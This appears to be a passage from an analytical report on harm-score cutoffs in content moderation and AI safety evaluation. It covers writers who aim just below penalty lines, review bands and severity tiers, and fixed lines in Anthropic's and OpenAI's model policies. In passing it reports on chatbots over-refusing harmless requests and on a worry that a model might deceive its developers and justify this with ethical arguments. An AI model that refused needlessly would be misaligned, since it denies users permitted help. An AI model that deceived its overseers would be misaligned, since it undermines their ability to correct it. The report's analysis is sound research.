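| 3 or higher | 8.0% (6.5% to 9.8%) | 5.0% (3.8% to 6.5%) |
| 4 or higher | 1.0% (0.5% to 1.8%) | 4.0% (3.0% to 5.4%) |

A company that wants a polite assistant might choose B from these figures, while one that worries most about dangerous advice would choose A.

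## Incentives for people and companies near the line

People who know that a penalty starts at a certain score can adjust what they write to stay below it. Companies can do something similar with the safety figures they publish.

### A penalty that starts at a line

Suppose a post with harm score s brings its writer a gain b(s), in attention or money, and more provocative posts bring more. The platform imposes a penalty F, such as a suspension, only if the score reaches the cutoff t. The writer's payoff is

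- b(s) if s is below t
- b(s) − F if s is at or above t

In the simplest case, the gain is linear, b(s) = k × s, where k measures how much the writer gains from being provocative. The table shows the payoffs of four writers when the cutoff is 0.7 and the penalty is 1.

| k | Payoff at 0.50 | At 0.69 | At 0.70 | At 1.00 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.69 | −0.30 | 0.00 | 0.69 |
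| 2 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 2.07 | 1.10 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 2.76 | 1.80 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Every writer with k below about 3.2 chooses 0.69, even though some gain far more from provocation than others. Writers with a higher k accept the penalty and go all the way to 1, because the penalty is no larger there than at 0.70.

Uncertainty about the score makes 0.69 a risky target. Suppose the classifier's score is equally likely to land anywhere within 0.1 of the score the writer aims for. A writer who aims for 0.69 then has a 45% chance of a penalty. With k = 2, that lowers the expected payoff from 1.38 to 0.93, so the writer does better by aiming for 0.60, which has a payoff of 1.20. But a writer with k = 3 gets 1.80 from aiming for 0.60 and 2.00 from ignoring the rule, so the uncertainty leads that writer to exceed the threshold. Doubling the penalty would make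 0.60 the better choice.

The platform can also start the penalty before the line. Suppose it shows posts to their full audience up to a score of 0.4, then reduces the audience steadily to zero at 0.7 and above. The gain is then 0.40k at a score of 0.4, 0.33k at 0.5 and 0.20k at 0.6, so all four writers choose 0.4. They still gather at the score where the reduction begins, but their posts are much milder.

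### People just below a jump in tax

Economists have studied the same problem in taxation. *Bunching* (Kleven, 2016) distinguishes a notch, where the amount someone owes or receives jumps, from a kink, where only the rate of change jumps. A harm cutoff with a fixed penalty is a notch, since the amount owed jumps at the cutoff.

Suppose a country taxes all of a person's income at 10% if it is no more than 100,000 and at 12% if it is higher. Someone who earns 100,000 keeps 90,000, and someone who earns 101,000 keeps only 88,880. Nobody should want an income between 100,000 and about 102,270, because they could work less and keep more by earning exactly 100,000. People who would otherwise have earned somewhat more than 102,270 may also cut back, so incomes cluster at or just below 100,000 and leave a gap above it.

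The same thing happens to writers who have a preferred score and dislike straying from it. Suppose a writer loses 25 × d² by posting at a distance d from their preferred score, and the penalty is still 1. A writer who prefers 0.8 loses about 0.25 by moving down to the line, and one who prefers 0.9 loses about 1. If 1,000 writers have preferences spread evenly from 0 to 1, about 700 are unaffected, 200 gather just under 0.7, and 100 accept the penalty, which leaves no posts between 0.7 and 0.9.

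Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, found clusters and gaps of this kind in Pakistani tax records. The clusters and gaps disappeared when a 2008 reform in effect replaced the notches with kinks for wage earners. The kinks produced no statistically significant clusters. A penalty that rises gradually should therefore cause less clustering than one that jumps.

Many taxpayers didn't respond to the notch. About 90% of wage earners in the income ranges that nobody should choose stayed there, as did 50% to 80% of the self-employed. People who had filed taxes before were less likely to make this mistake, so part of the reason is probably that many people didn't know about the notch. In Britain, fewer than a quarter of employees bunch below a notch even when doing so would give them more money and more free time, according to *Frictions and taxpayer responses* (2020).

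### Strategic classification

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models how people change their behavior to get a better result from a classifier. If a school admitted students according to the number of books at home, for example, parents could buy books that nobody reads. In the model, a "Jury" publishes a classifier and a "Contestant" then decides whether to alter the input. The Contestant gets 1 for being accepted and −1 for being rejected, so a change that turns rejection into acceptance is worth making if the Contestant values the money and effort it takes at less than 2.

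The Jury can allow for this by moving the cutoff. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which applicants are qualified if their true score is at least 50, each extra point costs a third of a unit, and acceptance is worth 1 unit. Applicants will therefore buy up to two points. A cutoff of 50 lets in unqualified applicants with true scores of 48 and 49, while a cutoff of 52 admits all the qualified applicants and no others, but those with true scores of 50 and 51 now have to buy points too. Similarly, a platform that expects writers to lower their posts' scores by 0.05 by disguising them could set its cutoff at 0.65 instead of 0.7. Writers of acceptable posts that score 0.67 would then have to reword them.

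Braverman and Garg also show that a classifier can discourage gaming by making some decisions at random. If the chance of acceptance rose by a third with each point, an extra point would be worth exactly what it cost, so nobody would gain by buying one. But once applicants report their true scores, the Jury can make more accurate decisions by returning to a sharp cutoff, so it has a reason to break its promise to randomize. The law may also require identical applicants to get identical results, which would rule out random decisions.

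In these models, a change that gets someone accepted doesn't make them more qualified. Content is different, because a writer can lower a post's score either by disguising an insult or by leaving it out. For this reason, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, see some benefit in crowding. In their model, a harmful trend tempts people to post more extreme content than they mean. A cutoff stops some of them at the line, which is closer to their own views. They therefore recommend placing the cutoff in a range where a lot of content lies, while limiting how many people's preferred posts the filter would block.

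This is a good argument against treating every cluster of posts below a line as a failure, since the posts might have been worse without the rule. But the argument depends on people toning down what they say, and the tests of the method used only synthetic data.

### What writers know about the cutoff

Taxpayers can look up the threshold and calculate their income, but people who post online rarely know how a classifier will score them. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West, 2022) studied 412 million Facebook comments. A classifier scored the comments for violence and incitement, and Facebook hid those above one cutoff and deleted those above a higher one. The researchers found no sign of comments clustering just below either cutoff. They had not expected any, because users don't know their scores in advance.

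This result doesn't rule out crowding near the rules as people understand them. In 2018, Facebook's published guidelines listed 18 types of violent or graphic content that it removed. Someone choosing a photo can check it against such a list. Professional publishers can also try many versions of a post and see which ones the platform restricts, so the model probably fits them better than it fits someone who loses their temper in a comment.

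People respond to penalties they notice. Facebook sent a warning when it deleted a comment, and Horta Ribeiro and colleagues compared users whose comments had scored just above and just below the cutoff for deletion. Among users with no recent violations, deletion reduced the number of comments that Facebook hid or deleted over the next week by 0.12 per person, from an average of 0.23 for users just below the cutoff. Deletion also made people comment less, but that effect faded within a few weeks, while the reduction in rule-breaking lasted at least four weeks.

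Hiding a comment had no significant effect on what its writer did later. Facebook gave no warning when it hid a comment, so the writer may not have known. Reducing a post's audience can discourage only writers who notice the loss and connect it with what they wrote.

### Facebook's policy on borderline content

Mark Zuckerberg's *A Blueprint for Content Governance and Enforcement* (2018) describes this incentive on Facebook. According to the company's research, posts get more engagement (clicks, comments and other activity) on average as they approach the line, wherever Facebook draws it, even when people say afterwards that they didn't like them. Zuckerberg's examples were sexually suggestive photos that fell short of nudity and offensive posts that fell short of hate speech.

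Facebook responded by showing borderline posts to fewer people, reducing their audience more the closer they came to the line, much like the falling audience in the example above. Zuckerberg argued that moving the line would not solve the problem, because the same pattern would appear below the new one. This also happens in the basic model, where lowering the cutoff from 0.7 to 0.6 moves the crowd of posts from 0.69 to 0.59. Moving the line still helps, though, because the posts at 0.59 are milder than those at 0.69.

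The note gives no figures for the increase in engagement and doesn't explain how Facebook measured it. The pattern could also appear even if the line itself attracts no one. If engagement rises with provocation and Facebook removes every post scoring above 0.7, the most engaging posts that remain will be those just below 0.7. With a cutoff of 0.6, they would be those just below 0.6.

Facebook published its rules for reducing the reach of posts in 2021. Stepanov (2021), in *Sharing Our Content Distribution Guidelines*, gave incentives for creators as one of three reasons for them. The change log in Meta's *Content Distribution Guidelines* (2025) shows what happened to the borderline policy:

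- In December 2021, Meta added hostile speech to the types of borderline content whose reach it reduced.
- In June 2023, it stopped reducing the reach of borderline content about vaccines.
- In October 2023, it removed the guideline on borderline content altogether, because it now handled such content through personalized ranking.
- In July 2025, it removed fourteen other guidelines, including one that reduced the reach of people who repeatedly broke its rules.

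Facebook now makes borderline posts less visible "for those who prefer not to see it" (Meta, *Types of Content We Demote*, 2025). These include posts with suggestive poses, profanity, gory images or borderline hate speech. Meta still reduces the reach of posts that probably break its rules, by an amount that can depend on how confident its systems are. This resembles the uncertain enforcement in the model, since a post can lose some of its audience without clearly crossing the line.

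Personalization makes the penalty for borderline posts depend on the audience. Suppose a borderline post gets 20% more engagement from each person who sees it, and Facebook hides it completely from people who prefer to avoid such posts. If half of a writer's audience has that preference, total engagement falls to 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6 of its usual level. If only 5% do, it rises to 0.95 × 1.2 = 1.14 times that level. The policy protects people who dislike borderline content, but it gives a writer whose followers enjoy it little reason to avoid posting it. Meta's decision in 2025 to require more confidence before removing posts may also have raised the line.

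### Experiments on toxicity and engagement

The best public evidence that toxic content increases engagement comes from an experiment run without the platforms' help. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension that recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For a randomly chosen group, the extension also hid, for six weeks, every post, comment or reply with a toxicity score above 0.3. The researchers chose this cutoff to capture text that at least three in ten annotators would call toxic.

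The extension hid 7% of the text these users would have seen and reduced the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%. They spent 9% less time on Facebook, a drop of 1.3 minutes a day, and saw 27% fewer ads there and 6% fewer on Twitter. They spent 22% more time on related websites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. A platform that hid this much toxic content might therefore lose visitors to its competitors.

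A separate survey experiment with 4,120 people supports Zuckerberg's remark that people engage with posts they don't like. People who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing by doing so. There was also some evidence that they would want more money to read hateful posts again than similar neutral ones, but profanity made no clear difference to the amount they would want.

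Two trials on Nextdoor, a social network for neighborhoods, found no such effect on engagement. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) describes the trials, which had 100,000 users each. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments only after someone had reported them, which reduced views of offensive comments by just 12%. In the second, it hid posts and comments as soon as they appeared if they scored 0.70 or more on Perspective API. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%, but people visited, read and posted as much as before.

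The different cutoffs may explain much of the disagreement. In the second trial's control group, offensive posts and comments made up only about 0.13% of what people viewed, compared with the 7% that the browser extension hid. Removing almost all of so little content may not change anyone's habits. The two studies also used different classifiers, and Nextdoor's members use their real names and talk to people who live nearby.

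The results also differ for users' own posts. In the browser experiment, people who saw less toxicity wrote posts and comments that were 30% less toxic on Facebook and 25% less toxic on Twitter. On Nextdoor, people wrote as many offensive posts and comments as before. Changes like those in the browser experiment may partly reflect people using the platform less. In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), the drop in toxic posts shared came more from people viewing fewer posts than from their becoming less inclined to share toxic ones. Lower use can't fully explain the browser result, however, because the average toxicity of what people wrote also fell.

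None of these experiments tests whether writers aim for the line. In the second Nextdoor trial, the filter depended on who was reading, so an offensive post lost the same readers whether its writer was in the treatment group or the control group. The trial could show how people react to seeing less offensive content, but not how writers react to losing an audience. None of the experiments compared engagement at several distances from a platform's line, or moved the line to see whether the pattern moved with it. They support the assumption that provocation attracts engagement, but the evidence for the specific pattern Zuckerberg described is still Facebook's unpublished research.

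### Developers and their safety figures

When a developer publishes the share of a model's answers that count as harmful, customers and regulators may react to whether that share is low. The developer can lower it by improving the model or by changing how it measures harm.

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 of a model's answers from 1 (harmless) to 5 (extremely harmful), and grades of 3 and above count as harmful. Fifty answers get a 3 and 20 get a 5, and the developer has time for only one of two improvements. The last column compares the improvements using the weights from the previous section, which count grades 2, 3 and 5 as 1, 3 and 100 units of harm. It leaves out any answers that already had a grade of 2.

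| | Reported harm rate | Units of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7% | 2,150 |
| Improve 40 answers from grade 3 to grade 2 | 3% | 2,070 |
| Improve 20 answers from grade 5 to grade 3 | 7% | 210 |

The improvement to the mildest harmful answers cuts the reported rate by more than half but reduces harm by only 4%, while the improvement to the worst answers leaves the rate unchanged but reduces harm by 90%. A developer that cared only about the reported rate would choose the less useful improvement.

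Changing the measurement may take even less effort. Hardt and colleagues connect their model to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it their goal. A developer can raise the grade at which an answer counts as harmful, use a more lenient judge or choose an easier set of requests, and none of these changes makes the model safer.

Choosing which results to publish can mislead readers even if every test is fair. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 5% of requests, and its developer runs ten equally good tests of 400 different requests each. The results will vary by chance, and if the developer publishes only the lowest, the reported rate will average about 3.4%.

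Developers have room to make such choices because changing the cutoff, judge or test can make a reported rate several times higher or lower, as earlier sections showed. But those differences don't show that anyone chose any of them because of the result.

The closest documented case comes from researchers who attack models and therefore want high success rates. The team described in the previous section gave its own attack 392 tries per request and a rival's attack only one. This favored the team's own method, whether or not that was the intention.

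There is even less direct evidence for the prediction that developers will concentrate on answers near the cutoff. Models trained with a pass-or-fail reward tend to improve up to the cutoff and little beyond it, but companies have other reasons to care about the worst answers, including lawsuits and their reputation. When OpenAI compared safe completions with refusal training, it graded the severity of unsafe answers as well as counting them, which a company interested only in its pass rate would have had no reason to do.

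Keeping a test secret makes it harder to prepare for, but Hardt and colleagues warn that information about a classifier can leak and that outsiders can learn how it works from its decisions. A developer can likewise learn about a secret test by submitting many versions of a model and seeing their scores. If an outside evaluator fixed the requests, judge and cutoff before seeing any results, and published every result, the developer could not pick the most flattering one. It would still gain more from improving an answer just above the cutoff than from improving a terrible answer that stays above it.

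## Review bands, severity tiers and fixed lines

A moderation system can have two cutoffs instead of one. It passes texts that score below the lower cutoff, blocks those at or above the upper one, and sends the rest to a person or a stronger model. The scores in between form a review band.

### Where to put the two cutoffs

The cost rule extends to this design. Let R be the cost of one review, and assume for now that reviewers are always right. Passing a text costs p × C_FN on average and blocking it costs (1 − p) × C_FP, so review is the cheapest choice when

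R / C_FN < p < 1 − R / C_FP

If a false alarm has a loss of 1, a miss has a loss of 9 and a review has a loss of 0.45, the review band runs from 0.05 to 0.55. It includes 0.1, the best single cutoff for those false alarm and miss losses. At a score of 0.1, passing and blocking both have an average loss of 0.9, so the band disappears if a review has a greater loss than that.

The review band also depends on severity. If missing lethal medical advice is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, such advice should go to review at any score from about 0.005 to 0.55, including the advice to stop taking insulin, which scored 0.22. If missing an insult is only half as bad as a false alarm, no insult is worth reviewing, because a review reduces the expected loss by at most 0.33, which is less than the 0.45 it adds.

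### How much work reviewers get

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 texts a day and its scores are calibrated.

| Score | Texts | Harmful texts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 | 96,000 | 480 |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 0.3 to 0.5 | 800 | 320 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 500 | 300 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 400 | 320 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 300 | 285 |

If each reviewer can read 400 texts a day and makes no mistakes, the platform has these options:

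| Rule | Reviews a day | Reviewers needed | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff at 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 295 | 1,200 |
| Review from 0.3 to 0.7 | 1,300 | 4 | 95 | 880 |
| Review from 0.1 to 0.9 | 3,700 | 10 | 15 | 480 |

Reviews in the narrow band prevent an average of 0.4 errors each. Widening the band adds 2,400 reviews, which prevent only 0.2 errors each. To find the last 480 harmful texts, the platform would need 240 more reviewers to read everything that scores below 0.1.

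Reviewers also make mistakes. If they misjudge 10% of the texts they read, the wide band has 865 errors a day instead of 495. Extending the band above 0.9 would then add errors, because the classifier misjudges only 5% of those texts.

Wang and Li object to Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label because they expect it to raise the cost of human review. Their own competing guard has no such label, which avoids that cost but means that software classifies the most doubtful texts without human review.

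### When the texts change

Most texts score low, so a small shift in the scores can add a lot of work for reviewers. If 1% of the texts scoring below 0.1 moved into the narrow band, the reviewers' workload for that band would rise by 74%.

In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a cutoff for review still works on unfamiliar material. They trained a small guard model on 1,000 safety cases, presented in several formats, such as a single request, a conversation, and a log of an AI agent using software tools.

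Part of the training aimed at calibration. It compared the guard's confidence on one version of a case with the average probability the guard gave the correct label on other versions. It penalized gaps of more than 0.05 and weighted overconfidence twice as heavily as underconfidence. If the guard was 95% confident about one version but gave the correct label an average probability of 70% on the others, the penalty was 0.2 × (0.95 − 0.70 − 0.05)² = 0.008.

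In the test, the guard decided a case itself if its confidence reached a cutoff and passed the case on for review otherwise. The researchers chose the cutoff on development data, where the guard had to decide at least 80% of cases itself. They applied the same cutoff to three new benchmarks. One of them, ATBench, contains long records of agents using tools. In the other two, the guard judges whether a behavior breaks a policy that comes with each example.

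| | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share decided by the guard, without calibration training | 34.1% | 41.9% | 40.7% |
| Share decided by the guard, with calibration training | 73.3% | 78.4% | 75.9% |
| F1 on those cases, without calibration training | 87.5 | 79.9 | 85.4 |
| F1 on those cases, with calibration training | 75.0 | 67.2 | 82.3 |

A team with enough reviewers for 20% of cases would have received 58% to 66% of all cases without calibration training, and 22% to 27% with it.

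The guard without calibration training was more accurate on the cases it decided, but it decided far fewer of them, probably the easiest ones. Pham and colleagues did not compare the two versions at the same workload, so the test doesn't show which one better identifies its own mistakes. Calibration training did help the cutoff carry over to new texts in this test. A developer could also restore the planned workload by choosing a new cutoff on an unlabeled sample of those texts.

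Restoring the workload doesn't make the guard's own decisions reliable. On PolicyGuardBench, the calibrated guard sent its least confident 22% of cases to review, but its F1 was only 67.2 on the cases it kept, compared with 64.8 on all cases. At that score, it still made almost one error, either a false flag or a miss, for every correct flag.

### Confident mistakes

Reviewers never see a harmful text that scores below the band. In the example above, 480 harmful texts a day score below 0.1, and even the wide band misses all of them. Real judges make such mistakes too. One tested by Lee and colleagues confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses. A guard that gives almost every text a score of 0 or 1, like the one Na studied, would send almost nothing to review, however often it was wrong.

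A platform can look for these mistakes by having people read a random sample of the texts that passed. Reading 1% of the 96,000 low-scoring texts would find about five harmful ones a day. Catching so few would not protect many users, but the daily counts over several weeks would show whether the classifier was getting worse.

### Separate cutoffs for allowing and refusing

A system with two cutoffs can also leave the middle alone. Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RISA*, describe a method that changes a chatbot's response only if there is strong evidence that the chatbot should have refused and didn't, or the reverse. It works as follows:

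1. The chatbot writes a response, and a program checks whether it is a refusal.
2. The request gets a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly it calls for refusal. Fixed rules assign 0.05 or 0.95 to clear cases. A small classifier scores the others from the chatbot's internal signals, unless a request is too different from its training data.
3. If the chatbot answered a request that scores at or above the refuse cutoff, a standard refusal replaces the answer.
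4. If the chatbot refused a request that scores at or below the allow cutoff, it tries again with extra guidance.
5. In all other cases, the first response stands.

The researchers set the cutoffs separately for each chatbot, using 100 harmful requests and 75 harmless ones that sound risky. They aimed for an error rate of at most 5% at each cutoff. If every request has a score, the allow cutoff lies just below the fifth-lowest score among the harmful requests, and the refuse cutoff lies just above the third-highest score among the harmless ones. A new harmful request then has at most a 5 in 101 chance of falling in the allow range, and a new harmless one has at most a 3 in 76 chance of falling in the refuse range. These limits hold only if the new requests resemble the ones used to set the cutoffs.

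The resulting cutoffs were 0.39 and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-3B and 0.57 and 0.69 for Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows each chatbot's results before and after applying the method. The HarmBench and Do-Not-Answer rows use harmful requests, and the last two rows use harmless ones.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: refusals | 68% → 90% | 67% → 98% | 77% → 95% |
| HarmBench: harmful answers | 20% → 7% | 29% → 2% | 6% → 1% |
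| Do-Not-Answer: refusals | 63% → 86% | 50% → 94% | 55% → 92% |
| Do-Not-Answer: harmful answers | 0% → 0% | 3% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| OR-Bench: refusals | 26% → 24% | 4% → 8% | 55% → 46% |
| XSTest, harmless part: refusals | 12% → 15% | 4% → 14% | 7% → 13% |

Refusals of harmful requests rose by 12 to 44 percentage points in all nine comparisons, including three on the harmful part of XSTest. On HarmBench, the extra refusals prevented many harmful answers. On Do-Not-Answer, the chatbots already gave almost no harmful answers, even when they didn't refuse, so the method mostly replaced safe answers with refusals. The 44-point rise for Llama reduced harmful answers by only 3 points.

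On harmless requests, only Qwen3-4B's improvement on OR-Bench and Llama's decline on XSTest were statistically significant. The method replaced 12 of Llama's 98 answers to harmless XSTest requests with refusals, which is 12% against an intended maximum of 5%. The excess could be partly chance, since the calibration set had only 75 harmless requests, or the XSTest requests could be of a different kind from those used for calibration.

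Correcting an unnecessary refusal is also harder than adding a necessary one. A standard refusal always works when one is needed, but a chatbot that retries a request it refused may refuse again. Qwen3-4B made a second attempt at 84 of the 200 OR-Bench requests. When Chang and colleagues used only this part of the method, refusals fell by about 20.

The method needs no reviewers because it keeps the first response when the score falls in the middle range. Widening that range made little difference. In a separate test, raising the refuse cutoff from 0.70 to 0.95 lowered over-refusal by at most 3 points and raised the rate of harmful answers by at most 3 points.

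### Severity tiers

A platform can also vary the consequence with the severity of the post. On a scale from 0 to 1, it might add a warning to posts at 0.2, hide them from most people at 0.4, delete them at 0.6 and suspend the writer at 0.8. OpenAI's safe-completion training applies a similar idea to chatbots, which can answer fully, give only general information or refuse.

Severity tiers require a score that measures severity, as FlexGuard's is meant to. If the score measures only how likely a text is to be harmful, a mild but obvious insult could score high enough to get its writer suspended.

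Each boundary between tiers is still a cutoff, but the penalty changes less there than at a single cutoff. Suppose the full penalty is 1, each of four steps adds 0.25, and posts are spread evenly over a scale from 0 to 1. Every score is off by 0.02, half of them too high and half too low. With a single cutoff, 2% of posts fall on the wrong side, and their penalties are off by 1. With four boundaries, 8% of posts fall in the wrong tier, and their penalties are off by 0.25. The average penalty error is 0.02 in both cases. Tiers spread the error over more people in smaller amounts, which is an improvement if one wrongful suspension is worse than four wrongful warnings.

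Writers would still gather below the boundaries. In the earlier model of writers with preferred scores, a single penalty of 1 made 200 of 1,000 writers gather just below the cutoff. With four steps of 0.25, a total of 400 writers would gather just below the four boundaries, although each would move half as far on average.

Penalties rarely rise in equal steps from one tier to the next. If a post in the top tier leads to a permanent ban and a post in the tier below is only deleted, the boundary between them has nearly all the problems of a single cutoff. A penalty that rises smoothly with the score, like Facebook's gradual demotion of borderline posts, avoids these jumps. But tiers are easier to explain to users, because a platform can describe "threats" and "insults" in its rules, whereas few people would know what to do with a formula that reduces their audience by 3%.

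### The case for fixed lines

Lawyers distinguish rules, such as a speed limit, from standards, such as a duty to drive safely. Rules usually take more work to write, because someone has to settle the details beforehand, but they are quicker to apply. Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours to write and one minute to apply, while a standard takes 100 hours to write and 20 minutes to apply. The rule saves time after about 2,840 cases, and a large platform can reach that number within minutes.

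Rules also let people predict what will happen to them, provided they can check whether they comply before acting. Drivers can do this with a speedometer, but writers can't see how a classifier will score a post. A fixed cutoff on a hidden score is therefore easy to apply but does little to help writers predict the outcome.

Standards can erode when moderators judge each case by comparison with earlier ones, because they may allow a post that is only slightly worse than one they allowed last week. If each exception raises the highest harm score they accept by 0.02, 25 exceptions raise it from 0.5 to 1.0, though each one looks small.

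Someone who wants dangerous help from a chatbot can keep trying new arguments. If each has an independent 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one of 100 works is 63%. A fixed prohibition applies however good the argument is, although the person may still get help by disguising the request.

People outside the system can recognize a breach more easily when the line is clear. A commenter in the LessWrong forum thread *Claude's new constitution* worries that a model caught deceiving its developers could always offer a complicated ethical reason, that some employees would accept it, and that the company might never conclude that its training had failed. If the developers had trained the model simply to obey, everyone could recognize disobedience as a warning.

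Fixed lines also prevent large benefits from justifying grave harms. Suppose an answer has a benefit of 50 and could contribute to a disaster with a harm of 1,000,000. A model that estimates the chance of disaster at 1 in 100,000 calculates an expected harm of 10 and gives the answer. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, the expected harm is 1,000. A few thousand test cases are too few to verify such small probabilities. The benefit may be just as uncertain, since anyone can claim that an answer will save lives.

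Prohibiting a subject also turns away people with legitimate questions. If one in 1,000 requests is malicious, a prohibition refuses 999 legitimate requests to block that one. This is worthwhile only if a dangerous answer does more than 999 times as much harm as a useful answer does good.

A fixed line removes the weighing of benefits against harms, but a model or classifier still has to judge whether a request falls under the prohibition. Under a ban on helping with biological weapons, for example, it has to judge whether a question about a toxin is part of a weapons project or ordinary medical research. That judgment still depends on an uncertain score with a cutoff, so requests can be misclassified.

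### Fixed lines in published model policies

Anthropic and OpenAI both combine a small set of fixed prohibitions with broader guidance. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behavior Anthropic wants from its Claude models, relies mostly on Claude's judgment. Anthropic wants Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out sensible rules itself, and to act well where such rules would fail. The exceptions are "hard constraints", things Claude should never do. Anthropic explains its reasons for these too, because it wants Claude to understand them and ideally agree.

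In *Claude's new constitution*, the post that introduced the constitution, Anthropic says it uses bright lines for some especially high-stakes behaviors because they can make a model's actions more predictable, transparent and testable. It doesn't use them everywhere because rules can work badly in unexpected situations or when a model follows them too rigidly.

Anthropic gives another reason for fixed lines, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. It keeps Claude's ethical judgment within the hard constraints mainly because it worries that its attempts to give Claude good values will fail. Like a classifier that makes confident mistakes, a model with subtly bad values might be confident in its judgment, so the limit shouldn't depend on that judgment.

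OpenAI's *Model Spec*, its public description of how its models should behave, also combines fixed lines, which leave nothing to weigh, with judgment about consequences. In October 2026, the company reorganized the document around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is minimizing harm, which, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), means respecting firm safety boundaries and taking account of the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions.

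The document also contains what OpenAI calls red-line principles, which apply to every deployment of its models. The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), rules out any use of the models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms", such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found these principles unchanged. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI explains that some of its public commitments also concern how it trains and deploys models, which outsiders can't check from a model's answers alone.

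Below the red lines, the Spec ranks its instructions by how easily someone can change them. Only OpenAI can set root-level instructions, users can explicitly override user-level ones, and guidelines are weak defaults that context can override. OpenAI can also move instructions between levels, so even a firm rule can be loosened later. The October update moved the principle about controlling side effects from root level to user level. Mowshowitz regretted the change, although it may make little practical difference.

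Another root-level instruction is that the model should treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. Without this instruction, a model could justify a harmful action by deciding that nothing around it was real.

Rules can also leave loopholes. To close one, the update bars the model from getting around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. Under the update, the model should also follow both the letter and the spirit of its instructions, but judging the spirit of a rule requires some of the discretion that rules are meant to avoid.

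Mowshowitz sees a growing contrast between OpenAI, which emphasizes rules of action, and Anthropic, which emphasizes character. OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command even when some people would disagree with the result. It argues that if models instead chose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be settling moral questions on a very broad scale.

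### Where the two sides part

Much of the disagreement between supporters of graded scores and supporters of fixed lines is about how far to trust the score. If a classifier ranks texts well and stays well calibrated in use, ignoring the differences between its scores wastes information. Supporters of fixed lines doubt that it will stay well calibrated. All the public guards that Pham and colleagues tested had a calibration error above 30 percentage points on at least one of the new benchmarks. With errors that large, a tier system may be sorting people by noise. But an unreliable score is also bad at detecting breaches of a fixed line, so this argument favors fixed lines only when breaches are easier to recognize than degrees of harm.

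The two sides also disagree about how severe a harm must be before a fixed line should replace weighing harms against benefits. A platform can restore a joke it deleted by mistake, and an insult it missed does limited damage, so it makes sense to balance the two errors. No number of useful answers makes up for helping someone cause mass deaths. Most of the dispute is about subjects in between, such as hacking, where the harm can be serious but many people have good reasons to ask. A fixed line there turns away many legitimate users, while a graded policy will sometimes help an attacker.

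Advance notice matters most when the system punishes people. Someone who could lose an account needs to know beforehand what is forbidden, and can learn far more from a plainly worded rule than from a score. A chatbot user who gets a refusal loses only an answer and can ask again, so unpredictability does less damage. But people can aim just below a line they can see, so a platform can publish the rule it enforces, such as a ban on threats, and keep the classifier's cutoff private. Writers then know what to avoid, and anyone trying to stay just below the cutoff has to guess where it is.
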